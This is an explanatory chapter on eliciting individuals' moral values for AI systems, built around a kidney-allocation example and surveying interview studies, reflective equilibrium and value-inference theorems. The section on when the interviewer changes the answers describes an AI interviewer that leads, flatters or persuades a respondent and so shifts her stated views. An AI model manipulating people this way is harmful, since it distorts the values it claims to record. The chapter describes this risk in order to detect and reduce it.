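A language model can also question the person directly. In an early test, described in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes by either inventing cases for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open questions. The moral topic was when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from the transcript.

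On the bread question, the interviews predicted people's judgments better than no information did, but not reliably better than a short paragraph people wrote about their own views. With only 20 to 30 people per method, though, the study could have missed a moderate advantage. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing. A small version of Ruth's problem also appeared in a task about valid email addresses, where one person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

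*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a chatbot interviews people to find the values behind their slogans. The paper defines a value as a set of things a person attends to when choosing, because attending to them is part of living well and not just a means to an end. If someone says that abortion is murder, the chatbot asks about meaningful choices they have made and what they paid attention to. It then writes a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of those things. Participants also judge which of two cards is wiser in a given situation, and their answers form a graph that links values to wiser ones.

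The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions, one of them about abortion advice. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out as the wisest. These figures are good evidence that people accepted the process, but not that a card would predict its owner's judgment of a new case. Ruth might feel well represented by a card about caring for the children a patient leaves behind, but the card wouldn't show whether she gives a child the same weight as two years of life or twenty.

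Later work has applied that test to larger interviews. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI system interviewed 1,052 Americans by voice for about two hours each about their life stories and social views. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey using different information about them.

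| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview helped a good deal, but so did an ordinary questionnaire. Neither helped with games in which people divided real money or decided whether to trust someone. The average error in these games was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and questionnaire together.

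*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) came closer to Ruth's task. An AI system interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour, on ten fixed psychological themes with follow-up questions. Participants then answered 25 dilemmas. GPT-5 predicted their answers correctly 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always choosing the other participants' most common answer was right 40.7% of the time. For 26 people, the researchers also compared follow-up questions tailored to the person with four fixed ones, and found no reliable difference.

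Another model then searched the transcripts for the cause. In 85% of the wrong predictions it examined, it found nothing that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's self-reported personality types, so they contained information about the person, but not the kind that predicts a choice in a dilemma. The study had 46 participants, too few to rule out that interviews improve predictions by up to about three points.

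Su and colleagues' audit also shows the danger of explaining choices after the fact. When the auditing model knew the answers, it found relevant evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions and only 15% of the wrong ones. When the auditing model didn't know the answers, GPT-5's predictions were about equally accurate whether or not the search found evidence. A model that already knows Ruth chose the parent will likewise find something in her interview to explain that choice.

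These studies suggest that broad interviews reveal a person's attitudes better than they reveal her trade-offs. Ruth's interviewer should ask about particular pairs of patients, what would change her answer, and which facts the table left out. The weights should still come from her choices. Su and colleagues recommend asking questions structured like the decisions to be predicted, but this advice is unproven, since their own fixed questions about compromises and broken rules didn't improve accuracy.

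### When the interviewer changes the answers

Some of the questions in Li and colleagues' transcripts were leading. One asked how societal structures create situations where someone "might feel compelled to steal", which assumes that they do. Another described someone who needed to feed a family and stole from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss, and both details favour the thief. The respondent judged the two details separately, accepting theft to feed a family but not to get back at the company, but a less careful person might have just agreed.

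Flattery is harder to spot. If the interviewer praises Ruth's rule as principled, she may defend it in the next case instead of judging that case afresh. A profile can also flatter, since nearly anyone would accept one that describes them as honest and caring. A recognition test like the one for fitted policies can catch this if the other respondents' profiles are written in the same style.

The interviewer could also persuade her outright, since conversations with AI systems can shift people's opinions. This risk may be greater in an elicitation interview than in everyday use, because the interview stays on one moral question and asks her to respond to arguments.

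Even slightly biased wording can distort a profile. Suppose the wording adds 0.2 to the score of any parent whom Ruth compares with a childless patient. In a tied case, she would pick the parent 55% of the time instead of 50%, but her apparent rate for a first child would rise from eight years of life to ten.

Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's interviews influenced people by comparing interviewees' later judgments with those of people who had only written a paragraph. They saw no shift, but with so few people per method, a change of ten percentage points on one question would have been hard to detect. Shifts in opposite directions would also have cancelled out.

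An elicitor can reduce the risk in several ways:

- *Give reasons for both sides.* If the interviewer offers Ruth a reason to choose one patient, it should offer an equally strong reason to choose the other, in random order. It should not praise her answers.
- *Have her judge some cases again, blind.* Ruth should judge a set of cases before the interview and again some days later, without the interviewer or her profile in view. Some answers will change by chance, but those changes should go in both directions equally often. If ten answers change and nine move towards parents, there is only about a 2% chance of so lopsided a result without a real shift.
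- *Compare the interview with a plain survey.* The developer of the interviewer should randomly assign people to the interview or to a fixed questionnaire on the same topics, then give everyone the same cases. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% on a single case takes about 1,600 people per group, though fewer if each person judges many cases.

If the blind cases show a shift, the elicitor should ask Ruth why she changed her answers. She may have heard a good argument that she still accepts on reflection, or she may have gone along with the interviewer. An elicitor who can't run the larger comparison can collect the judgments with a fixed questionnaire and use the interviewer only afterwards, to ask for reasons. This probably loses little, since a questionnaire predicted people's answers as well as an interview did in Park and colleagues' study.

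## Revising principles and judgments until they fit

Ruth's rule gives the kidney to patient A in cases 1 and 3, but she chose patient B in both. Suppose the elicitor has checked that this wasn't noise or a misunderstanding, and has asked for her reasons. Ruth now has to decide what to change. She could withdraw the two verdicts or amend the rule. Philosophers usually make such decisions by searching for reflective equilibrium, and the result here would be her endorsed policy.

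### The steps

1. *Collect the confident judgments.* The elicitor asks Ruth how sure she is of each verdict, and sets aside any that she gave carelessly or without understanding the facts. Her stated rule goes on the list too, since people can be as sure of a general claim as of a verdict on one case.
2. *Propose a principle.* It should account for as many of these judgments as possible. For Ruth it might be "One child counts for about as much as eight years of life."
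3. *Look for clashes.* This principle clashes with her stated rule. It also has consequences she may not have considered, such as favouring a parent of three over a childless patient who would gain 20 more years.
4. *Let her change either side.* Ruth can withdraw a judgment, amend the principle, or point to a difference between two cases that the principle overlooks. The elicitor shouldn't hint at which she ought to do, because an interviewer can easily shift people's answers.
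5. *Repeat.* Each change can create new clashes. If Ruth decides to count no more than two children, she should judge some more cases with large families.
6. *Stop when a full pass changes nothing.* If the session ends before that, the elicitor records the remaining clashes as unresolved.

Rawls, who gave the method its name, would also have discarded judgments that people make with hesitation. Knight describes an objection to this. Someone with far-right convictions may also feel, without much confidence, that equality and liberty matter. Discarding those hesitant judgments would remove the ones that might have changed the person's mind. It is safer for the elicitor to keep them on the list and mark them as hesitant.

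### Goodman, Rawls and Daniels

The idea comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1955 asked what justifies the rules of logic. He answered that people justify the rules and their particular inferences by making them agree, amending a rule if it leads to an inference they refuse to accept and rejecting an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. Goodman admitted that this is circular but considered the circle virtuous.

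Rawls brought the method into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He treated some convictions, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, as provisional fixed points, which a principle should match but which can themselves be revised. He later called the search for equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. In *Reflective Equilibrium* (2022), Kauppinen and Hirvelä note that most later writers have ignored this modest aim and treated the method as a way to justify moral beliefs. That aim is enough for an elicitor, who wants to know what Ruth accepts on reflection, whether or not she is right.

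Rawls distinguished a narrow version of the method from a wide one. In the narrow version, a person makes their existing judgments more consistent and finds principles that match them. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for each. Norman Daniels developed the wide version in 1979 by adding *background theories*, the person's other beliefs that bear on the question. For Ruth, these could include what research shows about children who lose a parent, or her view of what a hospital is for. If she learned that such children usually recover well, she might lower the eight years without changing her basic values.

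Daniels also required that background theories have some support of their own. Suppose Ruth defends the bonus for parents with a theory that medicine exists to protect families, and her only reason for the theory is that she chose the parents in cases 1 and 3. The theory then gives the bonus no support beyond those choices. It would give some if she had reached it by considering other questions, such as how hospitals should set visiting hours.

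Kauppinen and Hirvelä work through an example in which both principles and judgments change. Oona wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes, among other things, that hard work deserves a reward, that taxes should provide a good life for everyone, and that the American economic system is unjust. She sets the last belief aside because she suspects it comes from envy. Then she compares two principles, one that maximises total well-being and one that combines fair opportunity with rules that benefit the worst off.

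The well-being principle would fit her remaining beliefs quite well if she gave up desert and individual rights. Her background theory that nobody is truly responsible for their choices even supports giving them up. But she trusts her moral convictions more than her metaphysics, so she prefers the principle of fair opportunity. She then adjusts both the principle and her judgments. Taxes should pay for education and healthcare, not a good life for everyone, and she replaces "deserving" rewards with being "entitled to" them in both.

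If Oona had been surer about responsibility than about desert, the same beliefs would have led her to the other principle. The elicitor should therefore ask Ruth how sure she is of her background beliefs as well as her verdicts.

### A score for how well everything fits

Descriptions of the method usually don't specify how a person should choose between two ways of removing a clash. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) wrote rules that a computer can follow. Their model has a fixed pool of sentences on one topic and a fixed list of which sentences imply or contradict which others. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept, whether about single cases or in general, and these may conflict in ways the person hasn't noticed. A *theory* is a consistent set of sentences chosen as principles.

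The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three qualities:

- *Account* is how well the theory's implications match the commitments.
- *Systematicity* is how much the theory implies from how few principles.
- *Faithfulness* is how far the current commitments preserve the initial ones.

Each quality has a highest value of 1, and the total score is

Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

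The three multipliers are the score weights that Beisbart and colleagues used in their examples. They have nothing to do with Ruth's weights for years and children. The formulas for the three qualities are

account = 1 − (penalties ÷ N)²

systematicity = 1 − [(number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences the theory implies]²

faithfulness = 1 − (initial commitments dropped or denied ÷ N)²

N is the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its opposite as one. In the formula for account, the penalty is 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every implication of the theory on which the person has no view yet. Because of the squares, one misfit matters little when everything else fits and matters more when there are already many misfits.

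The program alternates between picking the highest-scoring theory for the current commitments and picking the highest-scoring commitments for the current theory. It stops at a *fixed point*, where neither step changes anything.

In one published example, a person starts with five convictions. Principle X implies convictions 1, 2 and 3 and contradicts 4. Principle Y implies 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts 2. X and Y can't both be true.

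1. The program picks a theory with two principles, Y and conviction 1. This leaves only conviction 2 unexplained. X together with conviction 5 would have scored the same, so the program chose between them at random.
2. The person gives up conviction 2 and accepts everything else that the theory implies.
3. The program removes conviction 1 from the theory. The theory loses a little account but gains slightly more systematicity. Leaving faithfulness aside, the score is 0.893 without conviction 1 and 0.889 with it.
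4. Since no principle now supports conviction 1, the person gives it up too.
5. Another round changes nothing.

The person ends up with convictions 3, 4 and 5. If the random choice had gone the other way, they would have kept 1, 2 and 3 and adopted the opposite principle. The preference for simplicity can also be harsh. Conviction 1 never contradicted Y, and the person lost it only because it stood alone. Ruth may be certain that nobody should be able to buy a place on the waiting list, a conviction that has little to do with years of life or children. An elicitor who followed the score mechanically would press her to drop it just to make her views simpler.

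### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues proved that the procedure always reaches a fixed point. There are only finitely many combinations of commitments and theories, and every change raises the score, so the procedure can never return to a combination it has left. Real people have no such guarantee, because they can think of new principles halfway through. Beisbart and Brun accept in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024) that some starting points may never lead to an equilibrium.

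A fixed point isn't always the best available combination of theory and commitments, because the program changes only one of them at a time. In 500 runs from random starting commitments, it reached the highest possible score 95% of the time. In three quarters of those successful runs, the theory also implied all of the final commitments and nothing else, which the team calls a full equilibrium. In another 500 runs, which used the team's four worked examples with random score weights, the program reached the highest score 88% of the time, and 65% of those runs ended in a full equilibrium.

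All these runs used the same seven sentences, so the percentages may not hold for other topics. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran a much broader set of simulations with four versions of the model. The results depended so heavily on details such as the size of the sentence pool and the score weights that Freivogel and Cacean declined to draw any general conclusion about how well the model performs.

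Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, also used simulations to test whether people with different views come closer together. The model increased agreement but didn't produce a unique result. Agreement probably rises more easily among simulated agents than among real people, because the agents share one pool of sentences and agree on what implies what, which real people often don't.

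People can also apply the method by hand. Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the Trolley with Reflective Equilibrium*, used it to reconstruct a philosopher's published argument that a bystander must not divert a runaway trolley from five workmen onto one. She concluded that one of the philosopher's changes of mind was defensible, but that the final position was not yet in equilibrium. An elicitor shouldn't expect Ruth to reach equilibrium in an afternoon if a professional philosopher didn't reach it in a finished paper.

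### Ruth's two options

Ruth can make her rule and verdicts agree in two ways. She can keep her simple medical rule and change her verdicts in cases 1 and 3, or she can add dependants to the rule and keep all four verdicts. The table's scores for the three qualities are invented for illustration, and faithfulness here covers only her verdicts on cases.

| | Keep the medical rule, change two verdicts | Add dependants, keep the verdicts |
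| --- | --- | --- |
| Account | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Systematicity | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Faithfulness | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Z with score weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.905 | 0.78 |
| Z with score weights 0.35, 0.15, 0.50 | 0.785 | 0.94 |

Both options remove the clash completely, so the weight on account makes no difference. The medical rule scores 0.3 higher on systematicity and 0.4 lower on faithfulness, so it wins whenever the weight on systematicity is more than a third larger than the weight on faithfulness. With the published score weights, Ruth should stop favouring parents. With the other set, she should admit that she favours them and write it into her rule.

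Someone has to choose those weights. Beisbart and colleagues say the method might require particular values, the values might depend on the topic, or each person might be free to set their own. They leave the question open but concede that the last option could make the method look arbitrary. An AI developer who set the weights without saying so would be deciding whether Ruth's principle or her sympathy for the children prevails, which is the question the elicitor wanted her to answer.

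But Ruth can't sensibly answer "How much do you value systematicity?" either. It is better to show her both finished policies and what each would do in a dozen new cases, then ask which she accepts. The score can still be useful for checking how much a recommendation depends on the weights. If one option wins under every reasonable set of weights, the elicitor can tell her so. If the winner changes with the weights, as it does here, the elicitor should leave the choice to her.

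The published formulas would treat Ruth differently than the table does. They count principles but ignore how complicated each one is, so "only medical benefit counts" and "one child counts for eight years of life" each count as one principle and score equally on systematicity. Suppose the pool contains these two principles and the four verdicts, and Ruth starts committed to her medical rule and her own verdicts. The medical rule contradicts two of her five commitments, while the dependants principle contradicts only the medical rule, so the program picks the dependants principle.

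Whether Ruth then gives up the medical rule again depends on the score weights. She gives it up if account has more weight than faithfulness, for example 0.35 for account and 0.10 for faithfulness. If faithfulness has 0.50 instead, the program stops while she still holds both the medical rule and a theory that contradicts it. This result is a fixed point and has the highest available score, but it isn't an equilibrium because of that contradiction.

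### What people do when they see a clash

A computer makes whichever revision raises its score, but people may, for example, defend a principle more stubbornly once someone challenges it. In 2015 the psychologists Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel tested whether a single counterexample could change how strongly people endorse a moral principle. Their participants strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle about saving the most lives, then considered a dilemma in which the vast majority of people think following the principle would be wrong. In two experiments, those who had seen the dilemma endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change lasted for several hours.

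So people do sometimes revise a principle in response to a case, even when no philosopher argues for the change. But the researchers chose a dilemma on which almost everyone feels strongly. Ruth's case 3 is a close call, and she may reasonably trust her rule more than her verdict there. A lower rating also doesn't show what people would put in the principle's place. They might have added an exception, or become less sure. The elicitor should ask the person to reword the principle, and ask again some weeks later, since a change that lasts for hours may not last for months.

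People can also revise their judgments without appealing to any principle. In 2012, the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described one way this happens, which they call moral consistency reasoning. A person judges two cases differently, and someone points out that the cases seem alike in every way that matters morally. The person then has to find a relevant difference or change one of the judgments. Campbell and Kumar think this regularly shapes people's moral thoughts and feelings, and works partly through emotion. If someone is angry about one case and indifferent to another just like it, the comparison pushes them to revise their feelings as well as their judgments.

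Their account is a theory built on existing psychology, and it doesn't measure how often people change each kind of judgment. It still suggests a good exercise for Ruth. The elicitor could give her case 1 again, replacing the two children with an elderly mother who depends on patient B. If Ruth now chooses A, she has to say what makes children different. She might answer that they have longer to live with the loss, which is a more informative principle than "dependants count".

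Knight discusses whether equilibrium needs principles at all, since some philosophers believe that ethics should stay close to particular situations. Rawls also gave a more permissive definition, which requires only that a person's judgments, general or particular, agree with one another. Under that definition, Ruth could finish with a consistent set of verdicts and no rule. An AI system would still need a way to extend those verdicts to new patients, so the analyst would refit the weights to her revised verdicts and ask her to check what the new weights predict.

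The order of the cases may affect Ruth's verdicts, as it did with professional philosophers. If an early case makes her change her rule, she will judge later ones with the new rule in mind. The elicitor can have her go through the clashes again in a different order and see whether she makes the same changes.

### Does the method preserve prejudice?

The most common objection to this method is that a person who starts with prejudices will end with more consistent prejudices. The philosopher Richard Brandt wrote that the method may be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Others have pointed out that a person could sincerely believe at the start that random killing is a duty, and nothing in the procedure would exclude that belief.

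Suppose a respondent always ranks obese patients last because he thinks they are lazy. Beisbart and Brun argue that the method can challenge such a view in two ways. The view may conflict with his other commitments, such as a belief that nobody should lose treatment over something they can't control. Background theories can also undermine it, for example through medical evidence that body weight depends partly on genes, or psychological evidence about how people form stereotypes. Critics who consider only the narrow version of the method overlook this second kind of challenge.

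Neither kind is certain to work. If he has no conflicting commitment and rejects the evidence, his policy can still be coherent. Beisbart and Brun reply that no method of justification can turn arbitrary starting points into sound conclusions, and that we can fairly demand only that people find and correct what is unjustified from their own position. This is a good reply if the aim is to describe what he accepts on reflection, but it doesn't ensure that what he accepts is decent.

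Simulations offer some evidence on how much the method changes people's views. Freivogel's poster *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* compares the formal model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds the smallest set of principles behind a person's initial commitments and then adjusts the commitments to fit them exactly. The other leaves the commitments alone unless they are inconsistent, in which case it drops one at random. Across 11,250 set-ups, the model did clearly better than these baselines only with certain score weights, mostly those that emphasize account and systematicity.

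A high weight on faithfulness protects Ruth's sympathy for children from a neat rule that she happened to state first, but it also protects the other respondent's contempt for obese patients. The formula can't distinguish a conviction worth keeping from a prejudice, because it only counts how many initial commitments survive. The elicitor can do more by asking where a judgment came from and which facts it relies on, and by showing the person evidence on those facts. This would help if the respondent's contempt rests on his belief about laziness, but probably not if he simply dislikes obese people.

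### Does it permit too many outcomes?

Two people who follow the method carefully can reach different conclusions, and so can one person on two occasions. Critics conclude that the method can't tell anyone what to believe. Rawls had already granted that there may be no single equilibrium even for one person, and that the equilibrium a person reaches may depend on the course of their reflection.

Individual profiles are supposed to differ, so disagreement between people is not a problem for them, but it matters when two people want to settle a dispute. Knight reports a suggestion by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that the two trace where their reasoning diverged. They may have started from different judgments, considered different principles, or resolved the same conflict differently. Once they find the difference, one of them may reconsider. If both remain satisfied, Scanlon would conclude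 that both views are justified rather than withhold judgment.

The elicitor should worry more that one person could reach several equilibria. Ruth might keep her medical rule on Monday and revise it on Friday to count dependants, and both policies could be coherent. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that reflection can make a belief better justified even if other beliefs would have been justified too. That may be an adequate philosophical defence, but it doesn't settle which policy an AI system should use when it has to recommend one patient.

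How much this matters depends on how often the outcomes disagree in practice. Ruth's medical rule and her inferred weights pick the same patient in roughly four out of five random pairs. The system can act on those pairs whichever policy she finally accepts. For the others, it should ask her or tell the user that her view is unsettled. The elicitor can find these cases by running the revision twice, some weeks apart, starting once from her rule and once from her verdicts, and listing the pairs on which the two results differ. If the list is short, the lack of a unique outcome is a minor flaw, but if it covers most of the difficult cases, she doesn't yet have a policy she endorses for them.

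### Versions for AI systems

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that AI companies already do something like this when they train language models. He compares the raw training text to unexamined moral reactions, and people's rankings of a model's answers to considered judgments. Rounds of testing and retraining then bring the parts closer together. In Constitutional AI, developers use a list of principles to correct the model's answers, but Brophy thinks the process lacks a way to use the answers to correct the principles. He wants developers to be able to rewrite the principles in response to a hard case.

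Brophy suggests scoring how well a model's judgments fit its principles; a persistently low score would trigger human review. This would be useful for the conflicts between written rules that researchers have found in OpenAI's Model Spec. The comparison is loose in places. Brophy's table lists constitutional principles among the moral principles and constitutions among the background theories, although the method needs these categories to be separate so that one can test the other. He acknowledges that a language model may have no beliefs to reflect on, in which case its designers do the reflecting. The paper is purely conceptual, with no experiment and no tests of individuals.

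In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm as a formal account of reflective equilibrium that can learn. They measure the *coherence* of a set of answers by the probability a language model assigns to all of them together. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to someone using mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 17.5% to mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair, even though the model assigns mustard a higher probability than mayonnaise for burgers alone. To find coherent answers to many questions, the algorithm picks one question at a time and draws a new answer based on its current answers to all the others.

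In their main test, a small language model answered sets of 100 school mathematics problems. In the best setting, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to a peak of about 46%, then fell to 35.6% by the end of 40 rounds. The researchers suspect that the program can pursue coherence too far, and suggest stopping early. In another test, a very small model could tell honest solutions from deliberately deceptive ones by how well several solutions fitted together, but it was fooled when it judged them one at a time. These results are evidence that coherence can reveal errors in mathematics, where the model has learned a lot about what is true. None of the tests involved the values of real individuals.

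The model's training determines which answers fit together, so applying the algorithm to Ruth would pull her unusual answers towards the patterns the model expects, a problem that doesn't arise in mathematics. If most people who favour parents also favour the young, the algorithm might change her verdicts on age to match. Pooling her weights with other respondents' has a similar effect, but there the analyst can see how far each weight moved. Beisbart's model includes a measure of faithfulness to her starting point, while Qiu and colleagues' score has no such term. They point out that developers can choose a different model as the standard. A model trained on Ruth's own judgments would be more suitable, but with only a few dozen to learn from, it would still rely mostly on what it had learned from other people.

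Researchers could test such a program by asking people to revise their own judgments and principles with it and without it. Some months later, they could give the same people new cases and show them both of the resulting policies, unlabelled. If people still accepted the policy they had reached with the program, and it predicted their new verdicts at least as well as the other policy did, the program would have helped them find their own view.

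## What the judgments cannot settle by themselves

Suppose Ruth's next cases also list whether each patient has a criminal conviction, and her fitted weight for a conviction is −0.60. At 0.10 per year of life, a conviction counts against a patient as much as six fewer years of life. Ruth may believe that people who have harmed others have a weaker claim to a scarce organ, or she may believe that crime is irrelevant but mark offenders down because of a dislike she would rather not have. An AI system acting for her should apply the penalty if it is one of her values and remove it if it is a bias.

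The table compares three explanations of the weight. Patient A has a conviction, and patient B has none but would gain four fewer years.

| Ruth's view of convictions | Value | Bias | Total weight | Patient her values favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They should count against a patient | −0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | B |
| They should not count | 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 | A |
| They call for extra help | +0.20 | −0.80 | −0.60 | A |

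Ruth's choices depend only on the total, so she picks A 45% of the time under every explanation. More answers would narrow the interval around −0.60 but would not show how to divide that total. An analyst who uses the ordinary choice model in effect adopts the explanation in the top row, because that model treats every steady influence on her choices as a value and only random variation as error.

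### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function, which contains the person's values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions and includes every bias and shortcut. An observer sees only the actions. Any values, for example that kidneys should go to whoever has waited least, can be paired with a planner that ignores values and produces Ruth's answers. That pair fits all her answers, so they can't rule out any values.

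Three pairs of this kind are especially easy to build:

- *No values.* Ruth cares about nothing, and her planner would produce the same answers whatever she cared about.
- *Perfect pursuit.* She values giving exactly the answers she gave, at one point each, and always picks the option with the most points. Even her misreadings were what she wanted.
- *Perfect pursuit of the opposite.* Every answer she gave costs her a point, and she always picks the option with the fewest points. She got every case wrong by her own standards.

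Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data can't help. The ambiguity in the overall size of Ruth's weights is harmless by comparison, but mistaking her values could be very harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that whatever an AI system does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make the system's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

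### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Any pair of values and planner that fits Ruth's choices is enough to compute those choices. So its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the choices alone.
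2. Each of the three absurd pairs needs little more than that program. For "no values", it takes one extra line saying that Ruth values nothing.
3. The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. A sensible pair also has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were, so it is probably longer.
5. Reversing both the values and the planner gives the same choices and adds almost nothing to the length. Even a sensible pair therefore has an equally simple twin with the opposite values.

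The argument for step 4 is not a proof, and the other steps require a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

People reject the idea that Ruth wants the wrong patient to get every kidney because of what they already believe about how humans act, and they didn't learn that from her answers. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions*. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows solely from what is.

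### Evidence for a value or a bias

An elicitor can still collect evidence about the penalty for convictions, but each kind of evidence needs a normative assumption of its own.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth regrets marking a patient down | Bias | Her regret reflects her values better than her choice did |
| She disowns all her verdicts that turned on a conviction, and asks to judge the cases with convictions hidden | Bias | She knows which information misleads her |
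| She keeps the penalty after long reflection | Value | Reflection brings people closer to their values |
| Almost everyone regards the influence as a mistake | Bias | What people agree is an error is one |

The essay *Normative assumptions* suggests using people's own statements about what they value, but warns that people sometimes lie or mislead. The theorem also applies to statements, because making a statement is a form of behavior. Ruth might say "I shouldn't have done that" because the interviewer looked shocked.

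Agreement about what counts as an error helps most with plain mistakes. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and hardly anyone would call that a value. If Ruth's choices followed the patients' file numbers, the analyst could remove the effect without consulting her. There is no such agreement about whether a conviction is an error. Even judgments about rationality differ between cultures, and one person may change their mind about which choice between gambles is rational.

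Knowing how a person reached a decision can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting as if he has it, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that she will. Seeing her reasoning would reveal her motive, but only if the observer knew what each step stood for. An elicitor who asks Ruth to think aloud has the same difficulty, since "he made his choices" could be a principle about responsibility or an excuse for dislike.

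### Attempts to get around the result

Later researchers have looked for assumptions weak enough to be believable and strong enough to rule out the absurd explanations. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two: that people pursue their goals fairly well, and that the observer already knows people's goals in some tasks and can learn from those how people go wrong.

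The team simulated agents that moved around a grid towards rewards, with faults such as overconfidence, short-sightedness or a weakness for nearby temptations. A neural network learned how each agent planned. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network was much less accurate than an exact planner, and its errors far outweighed the gain. Better networks would reduce those errors, but the method would still need one of the two assumptions. In Ruth's case, the elicitor could learn how she errs from pairs that differ only in years gained, where her goal is clear. That wouldn't reveal a bias against offenders, and Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different tasks.

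*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends assuming *resource rationality*, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Under this assumption, Ruth is more likely to be taking shortcuts than working hard to get every answer wrong. The assumption also gives more weight to decisions people have thought about longer. If Ruth's penalty for convictions shrank when she had more time, the penalty would look like a shortcut. But slow answers aren't always closer to a person's settled view, as one of the kidney studies found. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply in practice.

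Other researchers have dropped the assumption that the person's way of choosing stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the reward function of someone who is still learning. It replaces the assumption that the person chooses well apart from random errors with a weaker one.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether an observer can at least detect a bias. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options and learns which works best, while the observer sees only the choices. Suppose an option works half the time, and the user recognises every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes. The option then seems to the user to work 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of the time. The user will choose exactly as an unbiased user would if the option worked 70% of the time, so the observer cannot tell the two apart,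 however many choices it sees.

If the bias depends on what the user already believes, as confirmation bias does, the observer can do better by intervening to make the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a confident user with confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures are enough to tell the two users apart at any chosen error rate. The test can fail when the bias is the same whatever the user believes.

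Ruth's elicitor could try something similar by showing her good evidence that offenders look after their new kidneys. But if she still penalizes offenders, she may be dismissing the evidence, or she may never have based the penalty on a belief that they neglect their kidneys. The test is more conclusive in the mathematical model because the model assumes that every user wants the option that works. The elicitor can't assume that Ruth's values give convictions no weight, because that is what the elicitor is trying to find out.

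### Preferences that people build as they answer

All these methods assume that Ruth has values to find. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while answering, rather than merely revealing them. The main evidence is that people give systematically different answers when asked in equivalent ways. In experiments Slovic ran with Sarah Lichtenstein, many people chose a bet with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, yet set a higher selling price on the second.

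Suppose Ruth's choices imply that having a child counts as much as eight extra years of life, but when the elicitor asks how many extra years would give a childless patient an equal claim, she says four. On the constructive view, there may be no true figure for both methods to measure, because each method helped produce its own answer. Asking more questions of one kind would only make that method's figure more precise. The fairly stable answers in the kidney studies don't remove this doubt, because participants saw the repeated cases in the same format each time.

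*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a related reason for doubting fixed weights. When one option is better by one standard and worse by another, a person may find them incomparable. If forced to choose, the person may combine the standards using a weight that can vary from one choice to the next. Ruth might treat a child as worth four years in one decision and twelve in another. Her fitted rate of eight would then be an average that might not match any of her actual decisions. The paper doesn't treat such a person as irrational.

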